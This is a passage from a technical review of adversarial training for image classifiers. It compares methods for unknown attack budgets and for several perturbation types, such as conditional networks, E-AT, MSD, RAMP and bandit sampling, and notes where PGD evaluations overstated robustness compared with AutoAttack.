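An older result seems to contradict the table. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 levels and attacked all of them at 8. The network trained at 4 did best, with 60.3% robust accuracy against 200 steps of PGD, compared with 53.6% for the one trained at 8, averaged over three training runs. If this result held up, a developer could train at half the expected attack budget and gain both clean and robust accuracy.

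Wang and Zhang's unusual training method took a single large step towards the most similar wrong class and moved some of the label probability from the correct class to the others. They aimed to make the gradient of the loss small, which they took to be a source of robustness. However, small gradients can also just leave a gradient-based attack without a useful direction.

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on two of these models, both trained with a budget of 4. Their reported robust accuracies of 66.9% and 58.6% fell to 26.93% and 29.35%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model. The first model's accuracy was still 69.62% under AutoAttack's version of PGD with the usual loss function, but 29.73% under the version with a different loss function. Wang and Zhang had tested fairly carefully, running up to 1,000 steps and also trying Carlini and Wagner's margin-based loss function,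 but the lowest accuracy they found for the first model in the longest runs was 59.3%. Croce and Hein did not retest the models trained with a budget of 8, so these results don't show which budget gave the stronger model. The original scores were too inflated to justify training below the expected attack size.

### Varying the budget during training

The simplest way to prepare one model for many sizes is to draw ε at random during training. The objective gains one more average, over a distribution P of budgets:

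min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_ε∼P [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In each training step, the developer draws a budget, runs PGD within it and updates the weights on the resulting images. These may be barely altered in one step and altered by 8/255 in the next.

When Hou and Liu drew ε uniformly, the resulting ResNet-18 averaged 71.23% accuracy over the five attack sizes, against 69.79% for the model trained at 8/255. A fairer comparison is with the model trained at 4/255, which averaged 70.62%. These two models perform similarly: uniform sampling gives 87.59% on unaltered images and 39.21% against attacks of size 8/255, while training at 4/255 gives 88.51% and 36.57%. This is roughly what one would expect. The network has a single set of weights and no information about which budget applies, so training with uniform sampling produces a compromise between budgets, much as training at a fixed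 budget in the middle of the range does.

Uniform sampling can also give poor accuracy at the top of the range. In another of Hou and Liu's experiments, with budgets from 0 to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, a model trained with uniform sampling had 3.6% accuracy at 0.3, while a model trained only at 0.3 had 12.2%.

A developer can instead follow a schedule, for example raising ε from 0 to 8/255 during training. Starting with weak attacks may help networks that, like the small ones Mądry and colleagues trained, learn nothing under a full-strength attack. The developer still has to choose where the schedule ends, and the last part of training probably influences the finished model most. Random sampling also requires the developer to choose the distribution P, and favouring small budgets means guessing that most attacks will be small.

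### Letting the model set a budget for each example

A single ε also gives every image the same budget, although some images are much closer than others to the boundary where the model's answer changes. A change of 8/255 might push an ambiguous image well into another class but have little effect on a clear one. Several methods therefore give each training image its own budget, based on how close the current model is to misclassifying it.

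Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Training*, proposed a method that needs no budget from the developer. It relies on DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the model's answer. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run DeepFool on the current images and record the length of each change.
2. Compute the average length.
3. Cut every longer change down to the average, keeping its direction.
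4. Multiply all the changes by 0.9.
5. Update the weights on the original and the altered images together.

Suppose DeepFool needs changes of length 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 for four images. The average is 0.6, so only the last length is cut, giving 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Scaling then reduces these to 0.18, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.54. Each image now has its own budget, and all four altered images stay on the correct side of the boundary.

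The method cuts DeepFool's changes because the boundary moves a lot during training and DeepFool sometimes returns a needlessly long change. It scales them so that altered images of two classes don't meet in the middle with contradictory labels. For two training points and a one-layer network, Xie and colleagues prove that training on uncut, unscaled DeepFool examples can't reach the most robust boundary, which runs halfway between the points, though their own method can.

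The experimental support is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the blind model had 85.8% clean accuracy, against 84.0% for a network trained with PGD at 0.024 (about 6/255). Under a PGD attack of 0.03, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 46.8% and 46.6%. But an ordinarily trained network kept 39.5% accuracy in the same test, while Hou and Liu's ordinary network had 0% at 8/255, which is only slightly larger than 0.03. The attack in the 2020 paper evidently missed most of the errors it should have found, so the CIFAR-10 comparison is weak evidence. The networks were also small by present standards, and Xie and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack.

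On easier data, the blind method did clearly worse than training with a good fixed budget. With handwritten digits and an attack of 0.3, it reached 5.8% robust accuracy, compared with 93.8% for PGD training at 0.3. With photographs of house numbers and an attack of 0.01, the figures were 35.5% and 69.5%. A budget taken from the model's own distances reflects what the model currently tolerates and contains no information about the attacker. On the digits, training could have produced a model that withstands far larger changes, but the blind budgets were too small to do so.

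The factor 0.9 also partly replaces ε. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training, while setting it to 1 and removing the cut gives plain training on DeepFool examples, which protects more against large changes but lowers clean accuracy. In the digit experiments, a slightly tighter cut than the automatic one sharply reduced average robustness, and a slightly looser one mainly reduced clean accuracy. The automatic cut was a good choice there for Xie and colleagues' measure, which averages over attack sizes, but not for the attack of 0.3.

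Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, uses distances more directly. For each image that the model classifies correctly, training is meant to push the nearest boundary further away, so the distance to that boundary acts as the image's budget. Croce and Hein retested a published MMA model at 8/255 and measured 41.44% robust accuracy, below the reported 47.18%, with clean accuracy of 84.36%. Mądry and colleagues' fixed-budget model had higher clean accuracy (87.14%) and robust accuracy (44.04%), but it was also a larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

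Instance-adaptive adversarial training adjusts a separate budget for each image according to whether the model still classifies it correctly, and uses the ordinary loss on images the model already gets wrong. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) compared it with fixed-budget training on ResNet-18. Instance-adaptive training gave 82.53% clean accuracy and 47.89% robust accuracy at 8/255, while training at a fixed 10/255 gave 79.98% and 53.41%.

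They also tried a much simpler rule based on the model's confidence in the correct class. Images with confidence above 0.5 got the full budget, and less confident ones got 55%, 30% or 3% of it. This gave 80.90% clean and 51.45% robust accuracy. Both methods gained some clean accuracy and lost about twice as much robust accuracy, which looks like movement along the usual trade-off. A lower fixed budget might have achieved much the same, but the comparison doesn't include one.

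### A penalty in place of a hard limit

Azizmalayeri and Rohban's own proposal removes the limit on the attack and charges it for distance. The attack looks for

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂

where λ is the price of one unit of change. Suppose that on some image the loss rises by 2 per unit of distance up to a length of 0.5, and by 0.3 per unit after that. With λ = 1, the attack gains from moving up to 0.5 and loses from going further, so it stops there. On another image the loss may keep rising steeply up to a length of 1.5, and the attack goes that far. One price thus produces a different budget for every image. In their measurements, images that the model classified confidently and correctly received large changes, and images that it got confidently wrong received almost none.

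The search takes five steps. It starts from slight random noise, with a large step size and a penalty weight of λ/10 on the perturbation's length, so that it can first find a region of high loss. In later steps, the weight rises towards λ and the step size shrinks, which reduces the perturbation to a moderate length while keeping the image hard to classify.

There is an argument for why this should help with an unknown size. Let L(ε) be the highest loss an attacker can cause within an ℓ2 budget of ε. A standard result in optimisation, the envelope theorem, says that the slope of L at the budget corresponding to λ is λ itself. For a slightly larger budget,

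L(ε + Δ) ≈ L(ε) + λΔ

A small slope means a small mistake about the budget changes the worst-case loss only slightly. Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimated this slope in trained models and found an average of 0.38 for their method, 0.86 for fixed-budget ℓ2 training and 1.65 for MMA. If the attack is 0.25 larger than planned, the loss rises by about 0.1 in their model and by about 0.2 in the fixed-budget one. The approximation holds only for small Δ, so it doesn't cover an attacker with twice the expected budget.

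The measured gains are modest. Against ℓ2 attacks of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25, their model kept 62.39%, 54.17% and 46.52% accuracy, compared with 59.75%, 51.48% and 45.05% for fixed-budget training at an ℓ2 budget of 1.3, which also had slightly lower clean accuracy. Against ℓ∞ attacks of 6, 8 and 10/255, a model trained for ℓ∞ changes was 3, 5 and 7 points more accurate than theirs. All these figures come from PGD attacks.

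Azizmalayeri and Rohban concluded that the test budget hardly matters when comparing methods, since a method that is better at one size is better at the others. Their own results include a counterexample. A model trained on three norms at once scores lower than theirs at 6/255 (57.13% against 57.81%) but higher at 10/255 (39.97% against 38.84%). They also compared a narrow range of sizes. Over the wider range that Hou and Liu used, the best model changes from one size to another.

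The developer still has to choose λ. Azizmalayeri and Rohban suggest adjusting it until clean accuracy is acceptable. This is perhaps the most useful feature of the approach, because a developer can measure clean accuracy before deployment but has to guess the attacker's budget. However, acceptable clean accuracy means only that training hasn't reduced accuracy on unperturbed inputs too much, and it doesn't guarantee enough protection against attacks.

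### Networks with an adjustable setting

Another group of methods adds an input to the network, so that its owner can change its behaviour after training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, did this for the weight that training gives to altered images. Their loss is

(1 − w) · loss on the original image + w · loss on the altered image

When w = 0, training is ordinary, and when w = 1, the network trains only on altered images. Normally the developer fixes w and gets one balance of clean and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues drew a random w for every training image from six values between 0 and 1, used it in the loss, and gave it to the network as an input.

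The network uses w through small additional layers. An image network's internal signals are divided into channels, each responding to one kind of pattern. A small side network takes w and computes two numbers for every channel, a multiplier γ and an offset β, and the channel's signal h becomes γh + β. The main weights are the same for every w.

At first, changing w had almost no effect. On house numbers, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 left robust accuracy at about 62% and clean accuracy below 94%. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales signals by their average and spread over the data. These statistics differ sharply between networks trained only on unaltered images and networks whose training includes altered ones, and one shared set fitted neither case. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the network two sets, one for w = 0 and one for every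 other value. A single model could then move from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% and 37.32%, close to what separately trained models achieved. It also worked at values of w not used in training.

An owner can often say how much clean accuracy is worth giving up, so w is a sensible setting to adjust. Adjusting it doesn't help with an unknown attack size, because Wang and colleagues trained and tested only at 8/255. They also did not use AutoAttack.

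Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network takes ε as its extra input. The network converts a budget into adjustments in three stages:

1. It turns ε into a list of sines and cosines, Φ(ε) = [sin(2πωε), cos(2πωε)], where ω is a list of random frequencies. Feeding in the bare number worked less well, and so did a separate code for each budget.
2. A small side network computes from Φ(ε) a multiplier Γ(ε) and an offset B(ε) for every channel.
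3. The signal F(x) in the main network becomes (1 + Γ(ε)) ⊙ F(x) + B(ε), where ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication.

The adjustments are small. In the second layer of one trained network, Γ was 0.025 for ε = 0 and −0.011 for ε = 8/255. Before the offset, a signal of 2 therefore becomes 2.05 at ε = 0 and about 1.98 at ε = 8/255. Hou and Liu list 16 layers, all with similar changes, and interpret the pattern as damping the responses that a strong attacker could exploit. The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6%, while five separate models need five times as many parameters and five training runs.

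During training, Hou and Liu draw a budget, set the network to it and attack within it. They draw ε = 0 more often than the other budgets, three times as often for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Under PGD, this network averaged 74.66% accuracy over five attack sizes when set to the attacker's true budget, and 73.14% when kept at 8/255 for every attack. Training with uniformly sampled budgets gave 71.23%, training at a fixed 8/255 gave 69.79%, and an ensemble of five fixed-budget models gave 65.14%.

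The network also handled attack sizes between those used in training. At 6/255, it reached 57.63% accuracy when set to the next larger training budget, compared with 54.47% for the best fixed-budget model.

### Does one adjustable network match the specialists?

Hou and Liu write that the conditional network matches or surpasses the full set of fixed-budget models. This is nearly true for CIFAR-10 and PGD, but their other results are less favourable. The table below compares the conditional network, always set to the true ε, with two ordinary models. The comparison with the model trained at 4/255 uses average accuracy over the five attack sizes, and the comparison with the model trained at 8/255 uses accuracy under an attack of 8/255. The averages are calculated from Hou and Liu's accuracies.

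| Data, network and attack | Average, conditional | Average, trained at 4/255 | At 8/255, conditional | At 8/255, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD | 74.66 | 70.62 | 45.16 | 43.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 66.39 | 65.24 | 25.28 | 31.29 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, PGD | 76.17 | 73.60 | 46.63 | 45.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, AutoAttack | 66.84 | 69.92 | 24.47 | 37.51 |
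| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, PGD | 46.57 | 42.49 | 20.34 | 20.10 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, PGD | 50.05 | 47.68 | 22.21 | 22.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, PGD | 45.74 | 46.16 | 34.01 | 36.76 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet, PGD | 49.42 | 51.92 | 21.82 | 39.61 |

On Tiny-ImageNet with the wider network, the conditional model falls almost 18 points short of the specialist at 8/255. Its average is also lower than that of one plain model trained at 4/255, even though the plain model gets no information about the attack.

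The AutoAttack rows matter more because they cover the same networks as the favourable PGD rows. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers the WideResNet specialist's accuracy at 8/255 by about 8 points and the conditional network's by about 22. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from PGD missing more of the errors in the conditional network, as it did with Wang and Zhang's models. Hou and Liu write that the conditional network is at least as good as the best fixed-budget model under all three attacks they used, at every attack size. Their AutoAttack figures contradict this for both networks.

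A small test on text also gave a mixed result. Hou and Liu trained news classifiers against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, and let ε limit how different a replacement could be. At a limit of 0.3, the conditional model had the highest accuracy under attack, 53.1%. At the loosest limit, 0.9, it had 19.8%, below the 23.3% of a model trained at that limit. Training at the loosest limit lowered clean accuracy by only about one point, so on this task a developer could have assumed the strongest attacker with little loss.

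Even where the conditional network does well, someone has to supply ε. If the owner leaves the CIFAR-10 network at 0 and an attacker uses 8/255, its accuracy is 11.68%. Hou and Liu leave the problem of estimating ε from the input to future work. This is hard because an attacker who can make an altered image look unaltered would cause the network to run at its weakest setting. Setting ε to the true attack size also doesn't always give the best accuracy. Under a PGD attack of 4/255, the network had 66.36% accuracy when set to 4/255 and 69.80% when set to 8/255. An owner who doesn't know the attack size would naturally keep the network at 8/255, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about six points compared with setting it to 0.

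### Choosing a model when the size is unknown

Suppose a developer expects attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier to be at one of the five sizes, including no attack, but doesn't know which. The candidates are the fixed-budget models, the uniformly trained model and the conditional network held at 8/255. The developer could choose the model with the highest average accuracy. Another method, minimax regret, measures how far each model falls short of the best fixed-budget model at each size and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table gives these shortfalls in percentage points under PGD, with 0 where a model equals or beats the best fixed-budget model.

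| Model | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Largest shortfall | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 2/255 | 3.98 | 0.99 | 0 | 4.32 | 14.42 | 14.42 | 69.25 |
| Trained at 4/255 | 6.58 | 2.88 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 6.53 | **6.58** | 70.62 |
| Trained at 8/255 | 11.02 | 6.53 | 3.46 | 0 | 0 | 11.02 | 69.79 |
| Uniform sampling | 7.50 | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0 | 3.89 | 7.50 | 71.23 |
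| Conditional, held at 8/255 | 7.65 | 3.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.65 | **73.14** |

The conditional network has the highest average accuracy, but the plain model trained at 4/255, which uses no new method, has the smallest maximum shortfall.

The second result depends less on the choice of attack than the first. The largest shortfalls of uniform sampling, the conditional network and training at 8/255 all occur on unaltered images, where the attack makes no difference. Under AutoAttack, the largest shortfall of the model trained at 4/255 remains 6.58, which is still the smallest. The conditional network's lead in average accuracy depends on using PGD. Hou and Liu report only one AutoAttack accuracy for the network at this setting, 25.28% at 8/255, where the model trained at 4/255 reaches 26.78%.

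The plain average also assumes that the five cases are equally common, so that four inputs in five are under attack. Few deployed systems are attacked that often. If attacks are spread evenly over the four nonzero sizes, the model trained at 4/255 has a higher average than the conditional network once more than about 76% of inputs are unaltered. At 90% unaltered, a model trained at only 1/255 does better still, averaging 89.7% against 86.3% for the one trained at 4/255. But an attacker who can make changes of 8/255 will use them rather than pick a size at random, and the model trained at 1/255 then classifies 20.5% of the attacked images correctly.

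The shortfall rule needs no probabilities, but its result depends on which cases the developer includes. If the developer leaves out unaltered images because another safeguard handles them, the conditional network's largest shortfall under PGD is 3.07 points, the smallest of the models compared. If attacks of 12 or 16/255 are possible, the model trained at 4/255 would probably do much worse by this rule, but the developer would have to train and test at those sizes to find out.

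## Experiments on training against several known attack types

Training a classifier at one ℓ∞ budget, against attacks that change every pixel slightly, gives little protection against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. In Croce and Hein's *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had 48.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but only 7.7% against ℓ1 attacks of size 12. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, across ten leaderboard models, worst-case accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 points below ℓ∞ accuracy.

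A developer who can list the likely attack types can train one model against all of them. With ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on the list, the objective becomes

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over p in {1, 2, ∞} of max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Each attack type keeps its own budget εₚ. The added maximum over p means that the attacker can choose a different type for each image.

### Five rules for one training step

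Suppose the developer runs a separate attack of each type on one training image, and the loss is 1.2 for the ℓ∞ version, 0.9 for the ℓ2 version and 2.1 for the ℓ1 version. These losses lead to different updates under the five common rules.

| Rule | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| MAX (worst attack) | the ℓ1 version only, loss 2.1 |
| AVG (average) | all three versions, average loss 1.4 |
| MSD (steepest step) | a new version built from steps of all three types, loss perhaps 2.2 |
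| SAT (random type) | one version, each type with probability 1/3 |
| E-AT (two extreme types) | the ℓ1 version with probability 64%, otherwise the ℓ∞ version |

Tramèr and Boneh proposed MAX and AVG. MAX follows the objective directly but discards two of the three attacks. Even if the ℓ∞ loss had been 2.0, almost as high as the ℓ1 loss, MAX would have discarded it. AVG uses every attack, but it also trains the model on versions it already handles well.

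Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that both rules run each attack in isolation. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the types inside a single attack:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. From that point, try one ℓ∞ step, one ℓ2 step and one ℓ1 step, and pull each result back inside its own budget.
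3. Keep the result with the highest loss and repeat from there.

If the first ℓ∞ step produces a loss of 0.6 and the other two candidate steps produce 0.5 and 0.4, MSD keeps the ℓ∞ step. It may keep an ℓ1 step later. The final image always satisfies at least one of the three budgets, but MSD can reach it through a sequence of steps that no single-type attack would take.

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) draws one attack type at random for each batch of images. Its updates match AVG's on average but are noisier, and it takes about as much compute as training against one type. MSD takes about twice as much, and MAX and AVG take nearly three times as much.

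E-AT, the method from Croce and Hein's paper, also runs one attack per batch but chooses only between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It tracks the model's error rate under each attack and chooses each with probability proportional to that rate. If the model misclassifies 90% of inputs under ℓ1 attack and 50% under ℓ∞ attack, the probability of choosing ℓ1 is 90/140, or 64%.

MAX, AVG and SAT can train against any attack that produces an altered image, including rotations and shifts. MSD can train only against attacks that can be built up in gradient steps.

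### What Tramèr and Boneh measured

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained models against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of about 7.8. The model trained only against ℓ∞ changes reached 71.0% accuracy on them, and the model trained only against ℓ1 changes reached 66.2% on those. If robustness to one type did not reduce robustness to the other, a single model could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The ℓ∞ model's union accuracy was 16.4% and the ℓ1 model's was 53.1%. Training against both types raised union accuracy to 59.4% with AVG and 61.1% with MAX, and the MAX result was still about five points below 66.2%.

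One attack type made ℓ∞ changes to the image, and the other rotated it by up to 30° and shifted it by up to three pixels. Union accuracy was 65.7% for MAX, 65.2% for AVG and 8.7% for the model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

The models trained on two types reached 100% accuracy on their training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to find features that withstand both attacks. The theorem on conflicting types describes a task where no classifier can do well, but the conflict looks much milder on photographs at these budgets.

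Results were worse on handwritten digits. Training against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, ℓ2 changes of 2 and ℓ1 changes of 10 appeared to work when the test attacks used gradients, but attacks without gradients reduced accuracy to about 50%. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the first layer, which had learned filters that output zero for any pixel value below roughly 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are 0, so an ℓ∞ attack can't activate these filters, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can, for example by raising one pixel to 0.8. PGD, the attack simulated in training, doesn't find this change because the filter's output is flat near 0 and its gradient there is zero. The training loss therefore fell while the model remained easy to fool.

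### MSD and the quality of the ℓ1 attack

On the same digits and budgets, Maini and colleagues tested with both PGD and gradient-free attacks and measured union accuracy of 58.4% for MSD, 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of its training runs exceeded 50% robust accuracy, whereas only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40%. AVG gave reasonable results only after they raised its ℓ1 training budget from 10 to 12.

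On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, MSD reached 47.0% robust accuracy, AVG 40.6% and MAX 34.9%. MAX had beaten AVG on digits, and Maini and colleagues took this reversal as evidence that both rules are unreliable.

Part of the problem was probably the ℓ1 attack. Colour values have to stay between 0 and 1, and Croce and Hein (2021) pointed out in *Mind the Box* that earlier ℓ1 attacks handled this limit badly. Those attacks first cut the change down to the ℓ1 budget and then clipped any value outside the range. If an attack adds 0.5 to a value that is already 0.9, clipping leaves a change of only 0.1 and wastes 0.4 of the budget. Croce and Hein's attack enforces both limits together and adjusts the number of values it changes as the search proceeds.

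Under a test built around this attack, the published MSD model's ℓ1 accuracy fell from a reported 53.0% to 46.5%, and the AVG model's fell from 54.0% to 46.8%. Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy on any one attack type, so MSD's reported union accuracy of 47.0% was slightly too high.

The new attack made a larger difference in training. Maini and colleagues' model trained only on ℓ1 changes had 7.9% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks, far below the models trained on all three types. Croce and Hein also trained a model only on ℓ1 changes, but used their own attack to generate them, and reached about 60%. They tentatively suggest that the older attack always changed a similar number of values, so the network learned to resist only changes of that kind.

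When they later compared all the rules, MSD no longer outperformed MAX. Their results below are percentages for ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
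| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | **44.0** |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |

SAT and AVG perform almost identically, as their equal average updates would suggest, so AVG's extra attacks did not improve performance here. MAX's union accuracy is about four points higher than AVG's, but its clean accuracy is about four points lower. MAX's union accuracy is also within about four points of 48.1%, the ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy on its own attack. A model couldn't be expected to exceed that figure even if there were no conflict between attack types.

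### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

E-AT leaves out ℓ2 attacks because of a geometric argument about linear classifiers. If a linear classifier correctly classifies two altered versions of an image, it also correctly classifies every point on the line between them. A linear classifier that withstands the allowed ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes therefore withstands all mixtures of them. These mixtures include every ℓ2 change up to roughly √(ε₁ · ε∞). With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this is about 0.61, more than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The allowed ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes alone include every ℓ2 change only up to about 0.22.

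Deep networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein checked the argument by experiment. They trained with several pairs of budgets that had the same product, from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. All the models had similar ℓ2 robustness, as the formula predicts.

The practical use of E-AT is to extend a model already trained against one attack type. Three passes of E-AT through the data raised the union accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 42.2%. The other rules did about as well in the same number of passes, from 40.6% for AVG to 42.6% for MSD, though each pass took 306 seconds with MSD and 160 with E-AT. On a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, E-AT raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

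On ImageNet, one pass of fine-tuning raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7%, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255. Clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.0%. The method needs a robust network to start from. Fine-tuning an ordinary network gave low clean accuracy and uncompetitive robustness.

A developer who learns of a new attack type after training can fine-tune the model on it. This takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, but the model loses some protection against the original attack.

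### RAMP

Jiang and Singh tried to reduce that loss in *RAMP* (NeurIPS 2024). They observed that an ℓ∞-trained model loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness after a single pass of either fine-tuning on ℓ1 examples or E-AT.

RAMP first selects the two types that matter most. It compares the specialists' accuracies, each against its own attack, and takes the two lowest. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1. Training then creates an altered version of each image for both types and adds two terms to the loss:

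- the loss on the worse of the two versions, as in MAX
- a penalty for different predictions on the two versions, applied only where the model classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly

Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the ℓ∞ version and 0.3 on the ℓ1 version. The penalty pushes the model to treat the ℓ1 version more like the ℓ∞ version, so that it doesn't lose what it learned about the old attack type while learning the new one.

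When training from scratch, RAMP also uses ordinary training on unaltered images. In each round, it trains one copy of the model on unaltered images and another on altered ones, then compares how each layer's weights changed. If a layer's two changes point in broadly the same direction, RAMP mixes part of the change from ordinary training into the update, and otherwise it leaves that change out.

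On ResNet-18 trained from scratch, RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy with a strong penalty and 44.0% with the weaker one Jiang and Singh normally use. MAX reached 44.0%, and results varied by about 0.6 points between training runs, so RAMP's gain in union accuracy is negligible. RAMP's clean accuracy was one or two points higher than MAX's.

RAMP's gains over E-AT are clearer in fine-tuning. Union accuracy was 53.3% with RAMP and 51.6% with E-AT for WideResNet-70-16, and 52.7% and 47.9% for one WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet, Jiang and Singh report 20.9% for RAMP and 17.8% for E-AT with a ResNet-50. But Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% for E-AT on the same starting model, which is higher than RAMP's result. The tests weren't identical, so it is unclear which method is better for that network.

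### Choosing attacks with a bandit algorithm

MAX and AVG need more computation as the list of attacks grows, which makes them impractical for many types. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned against 21 types: the three norms and 18 larger visible or perceptual changes, such as fog, blur, JPEG artefacts and elastic distortion.

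Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), runs one attack per step and treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide the plays between the best machine so far and machines that might be better. CAS scores each attack type on three things:

- how quickly the model's loss on that type has been falling when training uses it
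- how the losses on other types changed while training was using it
- a bonus for types that training has rarely used

CAS estimates how training on one attack type affects the loss under another by dividing credit for the change according to how often each type was used. Suppose the loss under fog fell from 2.0 to 1.6 between two fog steps, and four of the ten steps in between used ℓ1. The logarithm of 2.0/1.6 is about 0.22, so ℓ1 receives 40% of that, or 0.09. The estimate is crude because the other six steps may have caused the whole improvement. However, CAS needs no extra attacks to compute it, and some of the errors should average out over many steps.

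Fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave these results, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Clean | Weighted robust average | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 84.62 | 51.41 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 83.56 | 51.50 | 2,391 |
| AVG | 84.56 | 51.46 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 84.44 | **52.07** | 47,824 |
| CAS | **85.26** | 51.79 | 2,408 |

PCGrad computes a gradient for every type and removes the parts that conflict. The times are averages over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number photographs.

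CAS beats random sampling by 0.38 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on CIFAR-100, about as much as results vary between runs. The difference is larger on house numbers, where CAS scores 57.76% and random sampling 55.91%. The best-supported finding is that running one attack per step works nearly as well as running all 21, with about a twentieth of the computation. The evidence that a bandit chooses attacks better than chance is weaker.

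Wang and colleagues report a weighted average across attack types instead of union accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each of the three norms has a weight of 6 and every other type has a weight of 1, so the norms make up half the score. On the house-number dataset, snow, blur and fog each have a weight of 6 and the norms each have a weight of 1. A model could do well on either average and still fail completely against a type with a weight of 1.

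### How the budgets decide the ranking

Jiang and Singh repeated their ResNet-18 training with other budgets. The table gives union accuracies for training from scratch.

| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets | Hardest type | E-AT | MAX | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | ℓ1 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 59.1 |
| 12, 0.5, 8/255 | ℓ∞ | 42.4 | 44.0 | 44.6 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | ℓ2 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Changing one budget can change which attack type is hardest. Union accuracy stays within two points of accuracy on the hardest type in every case, so the other two types barely affect it. A gain in union accuracy may therefore mean only that a method focuses more on the type that the chosen budgets made hardest.

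E-AT falls ten points behind MAX when the ℓ2 budget is 1.5, because it never trains on ℓ2 changes. This comparison is a little unfair to E-AT, since Croce and Hein recommend skipping ℓ2 training only if the ℓ2 budget is below the value from their formula, which is still 0.61 here. This condition also fails for the smallest ℓ∞ budget, where the formula gives 0.31, but E-AT does less badly there because it trains on ℓ1, the hardest attack type.

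RAMP's lead over MAX also depends on the setting. When training started from an already robust model, the lead shrank from 2.7 points to 0.1 at the smallest ℓ∞ budget, and from 1.5 to 0.3 at the largest ℓ2 budget. *S2O* extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty on weight statistics and reports the best union accuracy of the methods it compares at both of these settings.

A developer who overestimates the budget for one attack type can lose accuracy on clean inputs and against other attacks. When the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.5 to 1.5, MAX lost about six points of clean accuracy and three points of accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. If real attackers never make ℓ2 changes that large, these losses bring no benefit. A developer training against several attack types has to guess a budget for each, and each guess affects protection against the other types.

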